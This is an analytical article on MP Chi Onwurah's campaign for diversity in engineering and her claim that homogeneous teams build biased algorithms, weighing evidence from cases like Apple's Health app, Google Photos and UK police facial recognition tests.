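# Chi Onwurah on algorithmic bias, diversity in technology and who builds AI

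## Who is Chi Onwurah, and what has she campaigned for in engineering?

Dame Chi Onwurah is a British Labour politician and a chartered electrical engineer. She has represented a Newcastle constituency in the House of Commons since 2010. Since September 2024 she has chaired its Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a select committee of MPs that questions ministers and publishes reports, to which the government has two months to respond. Before politics she worked in telecommunications for two decades. She has long campaigned to bring more women, Black people and working-class people into engineering. She links this to the fairness of software, arguing that teams from a narrow range of backgrounds tend to build systems that serve other people badly.

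Her argument about software depends on a few technical terms. An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning data into a result or decision, such as a ranking of university applicants. In machine learning, programmers supply a large set of examples, called training data, and the system derives rules from the patterns in them, so programmers do not have to write every rule themselves. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a system's outputs impose on one group compared with others. It can arise even in a system that never uses race or sex, because other data can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for them. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race where ethnic groups tend to live in different districts.

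### From telecoms to Parliament

Onwurah left Newcastle in 1984 to study electrical engineering at Imperial College London and graduated in 1987. According to the government's *Birthday Honours List 2025* (2025), she designed the first double-sided surface-mount ISDN card, a circuit board for digital telephone lines, and played a large part in building Nigeria's first GSM mobile network. She moved from hardware towards strategy, as director of product strategy at the telecoms company GTS, director of market development at the wireless operator Teligent, and then partner in an American technology consultancy. She completed an MBA at Manchester in 2002. In 2004 she became head of telecoms technology at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, where she worked on how new kinds of network would affect competition and regulation. She spent some six years there before she began calling for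 new rules as a politician.

In 2010 she became the first Black woman to win a parliamentary seat outside London. Labour had just lost power, and for the next fourteen years she was a shadow minister (an opposition spokesperson) for areas including science, industrial strategy, culture and the digital economy. After Labour returned to government in July 2024, MPs from across the Commons elected her to chair the science committee, where she scrutinises ministers of her own party. She became a dame in June 2025. The official citation describes her as a longstanding campaigner for wider participation in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

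### The only one in the room

Onwurah gave her fullest account of her working life in a lecture to more than 300 staff and students at Imperial in October 2018. According to Salhotra's report for the college, *MP Chi Onwurah*, she said that as an engineer she had often been the only Black person, the only woman, the only working-class person and the only northerner in the room. At telecoms conferences she would speak to some 2,000 people and be the only Black woman there. "Everyone would remember me, but I wouldn't remember them," she said. Being memorable was sometimes useful, but she found the environment isolating. People asked whether she was really a qualified engineer, and when she became an MP, they asked whether she would represent only her Black constituents. She also recalled racist jokes in a student publication during her time at Imperial.

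In *Shadow science minister Chi Onwurah*, a 2011 article for the trade magazine The Engineer, Onwurah wrote that she had often felt excluded and came to see that she was "just not being actively included". She had no trouble with the technical talk, but sporting metaphors she did not follow and sexual allusions she did not want to follow kept her quiet in meetings where she should have spoken. She praised several male managers who wanted to encourage women, but said it was never their absolute priority.

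One person's testimony cannot establish how widespread such treatment was, but the small number of women in engineering makes its central claim unsurprising. Newton (1988), in *How Wise Are We?*, put women at 3.9 per cent of professional engineers and about 1 per cent of chartered engineers when Onwurah was starting out. A meeting of twenty professional engineers would therefore have included, on average, fewer than one woman. Her recollections of Imperial are harder to reconcile. In 2011 she recalled that 12 per cent of her classmates there were women, and in 2020 that she was one of only two women on her course. Both can be exact only if the class had about seventeen students.

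### Parity in 2741

When Onwurah arrived at Imperial in 1984, people told her that she belonged to the advance guard of an army of female engineers. "It didn't quite work out that way," she wrote in *Engineering change* (Onwurah, 2025). In a 2021 speech to the Engineering Professors' Council (EPC), and in her article based on it for Research Professional News, she said that women were 12 per cent of engineering students when she started and 14 per cent almost 40 years later. At that rate, she concluded, women would reach parity in 2741.

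The EPC's *Chi Onwurah MP Webinar Summary* gives the rate as half a percentage point a decade, or 0.05 points a year. At that rate, the 36-point rise from 14 per cent to 50 per cent would take 720 years, which counted from 2021 is 2741.

This is a straight-line projection from two very close figures, so small changes move the date by centuries. If the latest share were 15 per cent instead of 14, parity would come about 250 years sooner. Onwurah has also used other figures. In 2011 she wrote that the share had been 12 per cent in 1984 and was still 12 per cent, which would mean parity never came. For a lecture she gave in Liverpool in 2016, LJMU's *Women in STEM lecture series* gives 14 per cent for both 1984 and 2015, but for graduates. Her 2021 wording also leaves it unclear whether she meant students at Imperial or in the whole country.

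If she meant the country, her starting figure is about right but her final figure is too low. Newton found that women made up nearly 11 per cent of engineering students on university degree courses in 1985. By the time of Onwurah's speech, they made up 18.5 per cent of engineering undergraduates, according to the Engineering Council's *New report on engineering in higher education released by EngineeringUK* (2023). The Engineer's *EngineeringUK reveals higher education insights* dates the data to 2020/21. EngineeringUK, a not-for-profit body that tracks the profession, has published newer counts of students in *Engineering and tech in higher education* (2026) and of workers in *The engineering and technology workforce* (2026). Applying Onwurah's method to each series gives very different dates.

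| Women's share of | Earlier figure | Later figure | Points gained a year | Parity on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students, as Onwurah gave it | 12% (1984) | 14% (2021) | 0.05 | 2741 |
| UK engineering undergraduates | 11% (1985) | 18.5% (2020/21) | 0.21 | about 2170 |
| First-degree entrants, computing included | 17.7% (2019/20) | 20.4% (2023/24) | 0.68 | about 2070 |
| Engineering and technology workforce | 10% (2010) | 17% (2025) | 0.47 | about 2100 |

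None of these dates should be read as a forecast, because the series count different people and the fastest covers only four years. EngineeringUK also warns that falling response rates have damaged the Labour Force Survey, the official household survey behind its workforce figures, and that only the longer trends can be trusted. The year 2741 is best read as rhetoric, but the complaint behind it is sound, because women hold about one in six engineering and technology jobs, against 56 per cent of jobs in all other occupations. Campaigners in the profession now have a nearer goal. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *40 by '40* describes a collective of about 60 organisations that wants young women to make up at least 40 per cent of those on educational routes into engineering and technology by 2040. To reach that on degree courses, women's share would have to rise nearly twice as fast as it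 has recently.

The pattern for ethnicity is different. People from minority ethnic groups hold 15 per cent of engineering and technology jobs and 19 per cent of other jobs. For Black workers, the shares are 3 and 6 per cent. Yet 41 per cent of UK students starting first degrees in these subjects come from minority ethnic groups, compared with 32 per cent in other subjects. The comparison is rough because the workforce includes people who trained decades ago, but it suggests that recruiting more students would help Black engineers less than it would help women, and that much depends on what happens during and after the degree. Among students who finish, 23 per cent of Black students get a first, compared with 44 per cent of white students, and white graduates are more likely to be in work fifteen months later. Black Caribbean students are an exception, because few of them start these degrees.

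### The parliamentary group

Onwurah pursued this campaign mainly through the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on Diversity and Inclusion in STEM, which began work in 2018. APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and they have no official powers. Onwurah chaired the group, and its officers came from several parties. The British Science Association, a charity, ran its secretariat and compiled its reports.

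The APPG on Diversity and Inclusion in STEM looked first at schools in England. Its *Inquiry on Equity in STEM education* (2020) distinguished equality, defined as treating everyone the same, from equity, which means giving people with different needs what they require to do equally well. The group concluded that where inequity exists, the system has to change, not the young people in it. At 16, some pupils sit exams for separate qualifications in biology, chemistry and physics, known as Triple Science, while others take a combined course worth two qualifications. The group found that schools' role in this choice was producing inequity, most of all in the poorest areas, and asked the government to help every school offer Triple Science. It also called for a minister responsible for inequity in education, more specialist teachers in disadvantaged areas, better careers advice, and a review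 of science and computing exams to address the growing gender gap in computer science.

Onwurah had been making the same case for years against the view that girls simply do not like engineering. In 2011 she pointed out that women's share of engineering degree places in India in 2000 was twice the British share, and that Latvia had more than three times Britain's proportion of women engineers. "Are Latvian women more left-brained?" she asked. Differences that large between countries are good evidence against the idea that women have a fixed dislike of engineering, but they do not show which British habits or institutions are at fault, so they give little guidance on which remedy would work.

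The APPG on Diversity and Inclusion in STEM next opened an inquiry into employment in November 2020 and published its final report, *Inquiry into Equity in the STEM Workforce*, in July 2021. The group analysed official data for 2019 and found that white men made up 65 per cent of the STEM workforce. Women made up 27 per cent when health workers were included, but in engineering alone, 91 per cent of workers were men. Women were 29 per cent of STEM workers under 30 and 28 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, so there was little sign that the younger generation was more balanced. The group acknowledged that small firms had sent it hardly any evidence, which is a significant gap because 60 per cent of engineering employees work for organisations with fewer than 250 staff.

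It made three recommendations:

- The government and STEM organisations should lead a "STEM Diversity Decade of Action", with a member of the government's new science council responsible for diversity and a coalition of employers to pay for and evaluate practical measures.
- The government should create a statutory workforce data strategy. This would include a law by 2024 obliging more employers, smaller ones among them, to publish pay gaps for more groups than women alone, and it would add socio-economic disadvantage to the characteristics that the Equality Act protects.
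- Government and employers should move quickly to reverse the inequity that the Covid-19 pandemic had made worse, starting with a long-term Treasury study of its effects.

The Royal Academy of Engineering urged the government to adopt all of this. The academy was not neutral, since it had sponsored the group and given evidence to it.

### How the government responded

Ministers have no duty to answer an APPG. Engineering Update's *The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Diversity & Inclusion in STEM* reports that Gavin Williamson, then Education Secretary, replied to the schools report, but it gives no details of his answer. The workforce report seems to have received no direct reply. The department pointed to the government's Research and Development People and Culture Strategy in its answer to a later parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for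 Education*. Ministers had planned that strategy before the group reported, so it is weak evidence that the group influenced them.

The group's data was taken up more widely than its recommendations. In November 2021 the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which Onwurah now chairs under a newer name, opened its own inquiry and cited the group's figures in the introduction on UK Parliament's *Diversity and inclusion in STEM* page. In its report, *Diversity and inclusion in STEM* (2023), the committee agreed with the group that patchy data collection was hindering progress and that access to Triple Science was decisive for many pupils. It was less sure than Onwurah about causes, and reported no consensus among its witnesses on why girls seem less inclined towards STEM subjects.

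This time the government had to respond, and in June 2023 it promised a cross-government action plan to bring a more diverse range of people into science and technology jobs by 2030, but gave no timetable or specific commitments. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a plan to have a plan", and the committee's *A plan to have a plan* (2023) takes its title from his phrase.

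Onwurah no longer leads the APPG. It re-registered in November 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Diversity and Inclusion in Science, Technology, Engineering and Mathematics APPG* page lists her as an ordinary member. The closest its programme has come to success is a promise by the Labour government elected that year to make employers report pay gaps by ethnicity and disability. The promise was in Labour's manifesto, and no minister has presented it as a response to the group. It is also narrower than the group's proposal, because it would apply only to employers with at least 250 staff (Silverstein and Brennan, 2026, *Government to introduce mandatory ethnicity and disability pay gap reporting*). In March 2026 ministers published sample clauses instead of a draft bill, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2026). As of 12 May, the government had neither published the bill nor introduced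 it in Parliament, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026).

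## Why does she think that teams drawn from one background build biased systems?

In her blog post *On International Women in Engineering Day 2025*, Onwurah gives three reasons for wanting a wider range of people in engineering (Onwurah, 2025). She says that careers in science and innovation are exciting and should be open to everyone, that leaving women out wastes talent when the world needs more engineering, and that "diverse perspectives lead to better solutions".

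The reasons about careers and talent do not depend on the reason about solutions. A woman shut out of a good career has a grievance even if her team would have built the same product with her on it, and a country short of engineers loses by excluding capable people, whatever they would have designed. But neither is a reason to expect fairer software. Onwurah also needs the claim that engineers' backgrounds shape what they build, which she argued most fully in the House of Commons on 19 June 2019.

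### The argument in the Commons

Onwurah had called a debate about an algorithm that the Home Office was using to sort visa applications by risk. In her speech, which the website UKPOL published as *Chi Onwurah* (2019), she described herself as a "tech evangelist" and then made four claims:

1. An algorithm can be no better than its design and its training data.
2. The engineers who write algorithms are mostly alike in background: few are women, few belong to ethnic minorities and few are working class.
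3. The design "will necessarily reflect the limits of their backgrounds", unless someone makes a significant effort to prevent it.
4. By automating decisions, algorithms "industrialise bias".

From the first three she concluded that "unless algorithms are diverse by design, they will be unequal by outcome." The fourth is why this matters so much.

Few people would dispute that an algorithm depends on its design and data. Onwurah's clearest example of a design flaw was the automated residency check for EU citizens applying to stay in Britain. It searched tax and benefit records but ignored working tax credit, child tax credit and child benefit, which women are more likely to receive, so she expected it to disadvantage women. She also mentioned a dating algorithm that favoured short-term relationships because they brought repeat business. That fault came from a commercial goal, and engineers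 of any background could have built the same algorithm for the same employer.

Her description of the workforce was largely right. Two months earlier, *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) had reported that women were 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences, 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. Black people made up 2.5 per cent of Google's whole workforce and 4 per cent at both Facebook and Microsoft. But "ethnic minorities" is too broad a term, because in Britain the shortage in engineering is much sharper for Black workers than for minority ethnic workers as a whole. None of these figures covers class.

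Designs can reflect their designers because computer scientists often test new programs on themselves first. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, point out that the three most cited papers on face recognition all include their authors' faces among the test images. If nobody in the laboratory has dark skin, these early tests will not reveal that the program fails on dark skin. In The New York Times' *When the robot doesn’t see dark skin* (2018), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who has dark skin, recalled having to wear a white mask at the M.I.T. Media Lab before the software would detect her.

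Onwurah's words "necessarily" and "will be" suggest that a team's make-up determines whether its system is biased. But her exception for "significant effort" commits her to the weaker claim that it only raises the risk, because it allows a team of similar people to build a fair system if they work at it. A single fair system from an all-white, all-male team would refute the stronger claim, while testing the weaker one requires comparing many teams.

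Onwurah's remark about industrialised bias was a reply to technology companies, which she said argue that their results mirror society and are not their responsibility, and that employment and competition law already regulate the outcomes. Her answer depends on scale. A prejudiced visa officer affects only the applications they handle, and a rejected applicant may meet a fairer officer next time, whereas a flawed rule in shared software affects every applicant in the same way. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it applies equally to flaws that a diverse team introduces. Scale also makes repairs easier, since one correction can reach every user.

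### What "diverse by design" could mean

Onwurah did not define "diverse by design". It could mean that the team is diverse, that the training data cover the people the system will affect, or that the makers test the system on a wide range of users before release. Early in the speech she called algorithmic bias an example of how the lack of diversity in STEM harms technology, which suggests she meant teams. Later she asked the minister whether the visa algorithm was diverse by design, and asked separately who had created it, as if the phrase described the system and not its makers.

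Whether her argument holds depends on what the phrase means. If it means a diverse team, her conclusion conflicts with her own exception for a uniform team that makes the effort. If it means any serious attempt to allow for the people affected, her conclusion follows, but hiring is only one of several methods, since a uniform team can also gather broader data or recruit varied testers.

Companies can also diversify their data badly. In 2019 Google tried to add more dark-skinned people to the data for a face-recognition feature on phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

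### Apple's missing period tracker

One of Onwurah's two best-known examples is Apple's Health app, which Apple released in 2014 to bring a user's health data together in one place. Salhotra reports that in her 2018 lecture at Imperial, Onwurah said Apple forgot about periods "because nobody in the design team had them".

It was strange that Apple's Health app left out period tracking when, according to The Society Pages' *Apple's Health App* (2014), users could record their blood oxygen, falls and daily intake of molybdenum. Technical difficulty cannot explain the omission, because separate iPhone apps such as Clue already tracked periods (Live Science, *Apple's Health App Tracks Almost Everything, Except Periods*).

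Onwurah's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. Michelle Quinn of the Mercury News asked Apple for comment and received no reply, according to The Mary Sue's *Apple’s New Health App Tracks Everything But Your Period*. Quinn reported that 70 per cent of Apple's global workforce was male. If Apple had picked ten designers at random from that workforce, the chance of picking ten men would have been about 3 per cent. Companies don't pick teams at random, and engineering teams are often more male than the company as a whole. The team could therefore have been all male, but the company-wide figure is no reason to assume that it was.

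The Mary Sue suggested another explanation, that Apple may have avoided predicting periods because it did not want to seem to give medical advice. Forgetfulness also doesn't explain what happened after the launch. Critics complained loudly, but Larson's *Why won’t Apple add period-tracking to its Health app?* reported that the iOS 8.2 update still left out period tracking. Apple announced the feature only in June 2015, according to The Independent's *Apple's Health data app gets period tracking*. Part of the delay may have been development time, but by then Apple could hardly have been unaware of the problem.

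The example modestly supports the claim that a design reflects the limits of its designers' backgrounds. The support would be stronger if anyone outside Apple knew who the designers were. The example isn't evidence about training data or industrialised bias, because the fault was a missing feature, not an automated decision.

### The gorilla label

Onwurah's other example does concern training data. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Onwurah told the Commons that this happened "because only white people had been used to train it".

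That overstates what is publicly known. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training collection contained too few photos of Black people, not that it contained none. Yonatan Zunger, who was responsible for photos at Google at the time, wrote in an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* (2019) that the software also mistook white people for animals such as seals. He emphasized that the error about Black people was so harmful because racists had long compared them to apes, a history nobody had explained to the system. His account doesn't show that the software worked equally badly for everyone, because it lacks error rates for each group.

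These accounts all come from people who worked for Google, and they leave the exact cause uncertain. There is firmer evidence that skin colour can affect Google's labels. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that in 2020 Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", but labelled the same hand and thermometer as "tool" when the hand had a light overlay.

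The gorilla case therefore supports Onwurah's claim that an algorithm is only as good as its data. It is weaker evidence that the team's makeup was to blame, although the former employees also said that Google had asked too few staff to test the feature before launch. A later incident supports her exception for teams that make an effort. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company had fixed the fault before customers had access to the product. If Black employees caught the fault, the incident would also support diverse hiring, but the newspaper did not identify the testers.

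### Would a more diverse team do better?

One reason to doubt this is that every team, however diverse, has to work with data from the same society. In 2016 a student, Kabir Alli, searched Google for images of "three white teenagers" and got stock photographs, while a search for "three black teenagers" brought up news stories about arrests. Zunger argued that nobody at Google had chosen this result and that it reflected how the media used the two phrases.

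This refutes the strong version of Onwurah's claim but not the weak one, because engineers still make choices about data. In an interview for American Scientist's *First Person*, Google's Jeff Dean distinguished data that reflect an unfair world from data that don't match the cases a system will be used on, such as when a program trained on photos of North American weddings is used on Indian ones. More data can fix that kind of mismatch, and someone who has been to an Indian wedding is more likely to notice that it's needed.

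Engineers choose what a system predicts, even when its data record real unfairness. Zunger discussed COMPAS, an American program for predicting whether defendants will commit further crimes. He wrote that its makers had trained it to predict who would be convicted. Where police stop and charge Black people more often, that is different from predicting who will commit a crime. An engineer from a heavily policed neighbourhood might have spotted the difference sooner, but so might a criminologist of any background.

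A second difficulty is that one person cannot speak for a whole group. Onwurah invites this objection when she says that technology designed by "representatives of humanity" would be more humane. Stinson and Vlaad observe that a small company may not have enough employees to include every group that civil rights law protects, and that no company can sensibly employ children. Even people who share an identity cannot fully represent each other, since Black women face forms of racism that Black men do not. A lone "token" member has the impossible job of representing everyone, often on top of the technical work. Stinson and Vlaad accept that representation helps when the identity is directly relevant to the product, and give period trackers as one example. By that standard, Onwurah's argument is unusually strong for the Health app and weaker for visa software.

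Engineers may also see a problem but lack the power to fix it. This came up on 18 May 2026 at an evidence session on AI and harms to women, held by the parliamentary group that Onwurah used to chair. According to The Microbiologist (2026), whose writer attended for one of the group's sponsors, panellists linked these harms to the shortage of women in AI development, but stressed that diversity is not enough unless organisations also share power. The writer added that diverse teams could not have eradicated the harms, but with real inclusion and power might have helped to predict and act on them. This is close to the weak reading of Onwurah's claim, but adds the condition that diverse teams need inclusion and power. It is expert opinion, and the account describes no comparison between teams that had such power and teams that did not. Onwurah's speech also called for regulation, so she does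 not rely on engineers alone.

### Emergent expertise

Stinson and Vlaad supply the strongest version of her case. They think that appeals to fairness rarely persuade people who work in AI, many of whom hear them as requests to hire the unqualified, so they argue from knowledge instead. Engineers have technical expertise. Other people have what the paper calls standpoint expertise, which comes from living in a particular social position and reflecting on it. Belonging to a group does not confer it automatically. When the two kinds combine, a team can come to know things that no member knew alone, and the authors call this emergent expertise. It has four conditions:

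- Some members have the relevant technical expertise.
- Some have the relevant standpoint expertise.
- Some have a degree of both, so that they can interpret between the others.
- The members actually talk to one another across the divide.

Meeting the conditions makes emergent expertise possible but does not guarantee it. The main historical example is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Activists, many of them gay men, learned enough medical vocabulary to join the scientists' debates. They objected to trials built around rigid standards and tightly controlled variables while people were dying every day. Working with doctors, they helped develop more pragmatic trials that put usable treatments first.

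Airport body scanners in the United States are an example closer to software. Before each scan, a staff member judges the traveller's sex and presses a pink or blue button, and the machine compares the body with a female or male model. Many trans people set off an alert whichever button is pressed. Trans travellers discovered the pattern by comparing their experiences, but they could explain it only after learning about the buttons from airport workers.

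This account fixes several weaknesses in Onwurah's argument. It replaces the vague "limits of their backgrounds" with a specific gap in a team's knowledge. Nobody has to represent a whole group, because what matters is the knowledge a new member adds to the team. The account also explains her exception for effort, since a white engineer who has studied racism seriously can help colleagues understand each other. Onwurah has recalled keeping quiet in meetings where she should have spoken, and the account shows why having people from different backgrounds on a team is not enough, since the team gains nothing from what they know if they keep quiet.

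It fits less well with a campaign that measures progress by parity. Stinson and Vlaad argue that matching the population's make-up is a relatively poor way to gain new knowledge, because a company could keep hiring from large groups that already have a voice in its teams. Stinson and Vlaad would first look for perspectives that the teams lack entirely.

The evidence for emergent expertise is suggestive but not conclusive. The authors chose cases that illustrate their idea, and they did not measure how often such teams succeed. They also cite computer simulations by Hong and Page, in which randomly chosen teams of problem-solvers beat teams of the best individuals. In later simulations by Grim and colleagues, experts sometimes won when their skill carried over from one problem to the next. The cases also give weaker support to an argument about hiring, because the AIDS activists did not work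 for the laboratories, nor the trans travellers for the scanner manufacturers. A company with a uniform workforce could gain much of the same knowledge by paying the people its product affects to help design it, if it also gave them the power to change the result.

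## Does the evidence show that it matters who builds a system?

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task, varied their data and instructions at random, and compared the programs that people of different backgrounds wrote. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of Onwurah's argument, and it supports what she says about data much better than what she says about engineers.

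### Four hundred engineers, one task

About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers who averaged almost four years of work experience. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from biographical details like those on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. These people had all taken a standard OECD test, so the researchers could check the predictions against real scores. The researchers also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

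They assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

- biased training data, from a sample that did not represent the population
- representative training data
- the biased data, with a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data, with the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for an unrepresentative sample

Within each condition, the researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions. An earlier abstract of the study, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. A program trained on such a sample can learn the stereotype as if it were true.

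Most of the bias came from the biased data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of that improvement came from effort, because they worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder. These results suggest that the "significant effort" Onwurah asks of uniform teams requires skill as well as good intentions.

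Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were women, belonged to a minority, or showed little bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate gender with careers. This counts against the idea that engineers simply pass their own outlook on to their programs, but it does not prove that there is no difference. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, or about 20 people, with five in each condition. With so few, the experiment could have missed even a large difference. The result for women is firmer, because they made up 29 per cent of the engineers.

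### Why mixed pairs did better

Background did matter in one respect. The errors of two men's programs tended to be more alike than those of a man's and a woman's. Averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs therefore gave more accurate results than averaging those of two men's programs.

Averaging the outputs of two programs reduces error more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose that the programs are equally accurate, that neither tends to err high or low, and that the errors of each have variance V, a measure of how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, so that r is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The variance of the average's error is then (V + V + 2rV)/4, or V(1 + r)/2. Using numbers that do not come from the study, r = 0.8 gives 0.9V and r = 0.2 gives 0.6V. Averaging removes 10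 per cent of the error variance in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, although the individual programs are no more accurate.

Averaging does not remove a bias that both programs share. If both rate women five points too low, so does their average. If one rates them five points too low and the other one point too low, the average is three points too low, which is worse than using the better program alone. The finding is therefore a good argument that mixed teams improve accuracy, but a weaker argument that they produce the fairness Onwurah has in mind. Press coverage blurred this distinction. VentureBeat ran the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, although the article reported that individuals of every group were about equally biased.

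The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers formed hypothetical teams by combining their predictions afterwards. The experiment therefore could not test whether colleagues catch each other's mistakes or develop the emergent expertise that Stinson and Vlaad describe.

The engineers also did not choose the problem or gather the data, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of team diversity at those stages. Onwurah's argument may be strongest there, since a varied team might notice that a feature is missing or a sample is unrepresentative.

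### Newer studies of teams

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) looked at one of these earlier stages, the choice of what to build. They randomly paired 54 software students and asked each pair to rank 24 possible features of an AI system for approving loans. Eight features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would have singled out applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra checks. They then compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with the 14 that did not.

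The pairs with an LGBTQ member made 6.92 pro-fairness decisions on average, out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the others. The paper's title claims more than this gap of 0.42 decisions can support. The sample was too small for significance tests, and the researchers decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, because that split produced groups of similar size. The pairs with an LGBTQ member may also just have been stricter, since they rejected more of the risky features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones (1.69 against 2.21). The published results leave out the neutral features, which would help show whether they were stricter overall.

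Other recent studies record what engineers believe. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals from four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. Interviewees thought that diversity helped their teams spot bias and question assumptions, but the researchers did not measure bias in the products. Practitioners in a case study, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), also saw a uniform team as a warning sign, and stressed that diversity includes more than demographics. These accounts are useful for understanding how diversity might help, but people who value diverse teams may also be more inclined to credit them with good results.

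Attitudes may matter more than background. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) asked 263 programmers in the United States to read a text that either stressed or denied programmers' responsibility for bias. On a seven-point scale, the intention to correct bias averaged 5.36 among those who read that they were responsible and 4.72 among the rest. Nearly all of the effect came from programmers who were less committed to equality between groups, whose scores were 5.02 and 3.71 respectively. Women were more egalitarian than men on average, which gives Onwurah some indirect support, but an employer could also influence men's intentions by making responsibility part of the job. Stronger intentions may not produce fairer systems, though, and in Cowgill's experiment a reminder about bias did little to reduce it.

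There is even less direct evidence for large language models. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describe a test in which GPT-4, since retired, and Microsoft Copilot assessed 300 candidate profiles for software engineering jobs. Both favoured men, especially for senior roles. The result is relevant to a campaign about who becomes an engineer, but it does not show that a different team would have built a fairer model. No study seems to have compared language models by the make-up of the teams that built them. Such a study would be hard to run because few companies build the largest models, and they differ in their data and methods as well as their staff.

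### Facial recognition in British policing

On 27 January 2020, MPs questioned the Home Office minister Kit Malthouse about police use of facial recognition. Onwurah told him that the technology "automates the prejudices of those who design it" and the limitations of its training data, and asked what minimum standards he would set before police rolled it out. Malthouse did not name any, but said that the trials had so far produced no evidence of a disproportionate effect and that the Metropolitan Police would publish the results of every deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2020).

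Later tests give each of them some support. Facial recognition software gives every pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match only when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used (Mansfield 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). According to Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, false matches in live recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a watchlist, did not vary significantly by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. A 2026 NPL test of another live system, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, also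 found no significant differences at two of the thresholds it examined. These results favour Malthouse, provided police use the right settings.

Results for the Police National Database support Onwurah's argument. Officers use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos. They make some 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes a test of the software. Testers used photos of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 custody photos, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The table shows how often the software returned a false candidate when the person was not in the database.

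| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, although the white figure is so small that any exact ratio would be unreliable. The gap between Black women and Black men is also significant, and comparing results only by race would have missed it. At 0.85, the differences were too small for the National Physical Laboratory to call significant, but with about 400 volunteers, there could still be real differences.

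Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false candidates in the test, but when the right person was in the database, the share of searches that found them fell from 99.0 to 91.9 per cent. The Home Office's summary does not give the threshold the police use, but the Home Office says their setting finds the right person over 99 per cent of the time. Based on the laboratory's figures, that implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the error rates are most unequal.

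These rates do not measure wrongful arrests, because a trained operator and an investigating officer check the candidates, and the real database does not hold equal numbers from each group. The people at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. Even so, a system in national use had a serious bias, and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not know. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

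The tests support Onwurah's call for standards more than her explanation of the bias. NPL measured the software's errors and did not investigate its designers or training data. Buyers and users also clearly played a part, through choices that a more diverse design team would not have controlled. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Home Office was still using a 2020 version of the company's software after several updates. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

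NPL also concluded that whose faces the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates when searches covered all six groups equally. When NPL adjusted the searches to match arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent, while white men's rose from 4 to 29 per cent.
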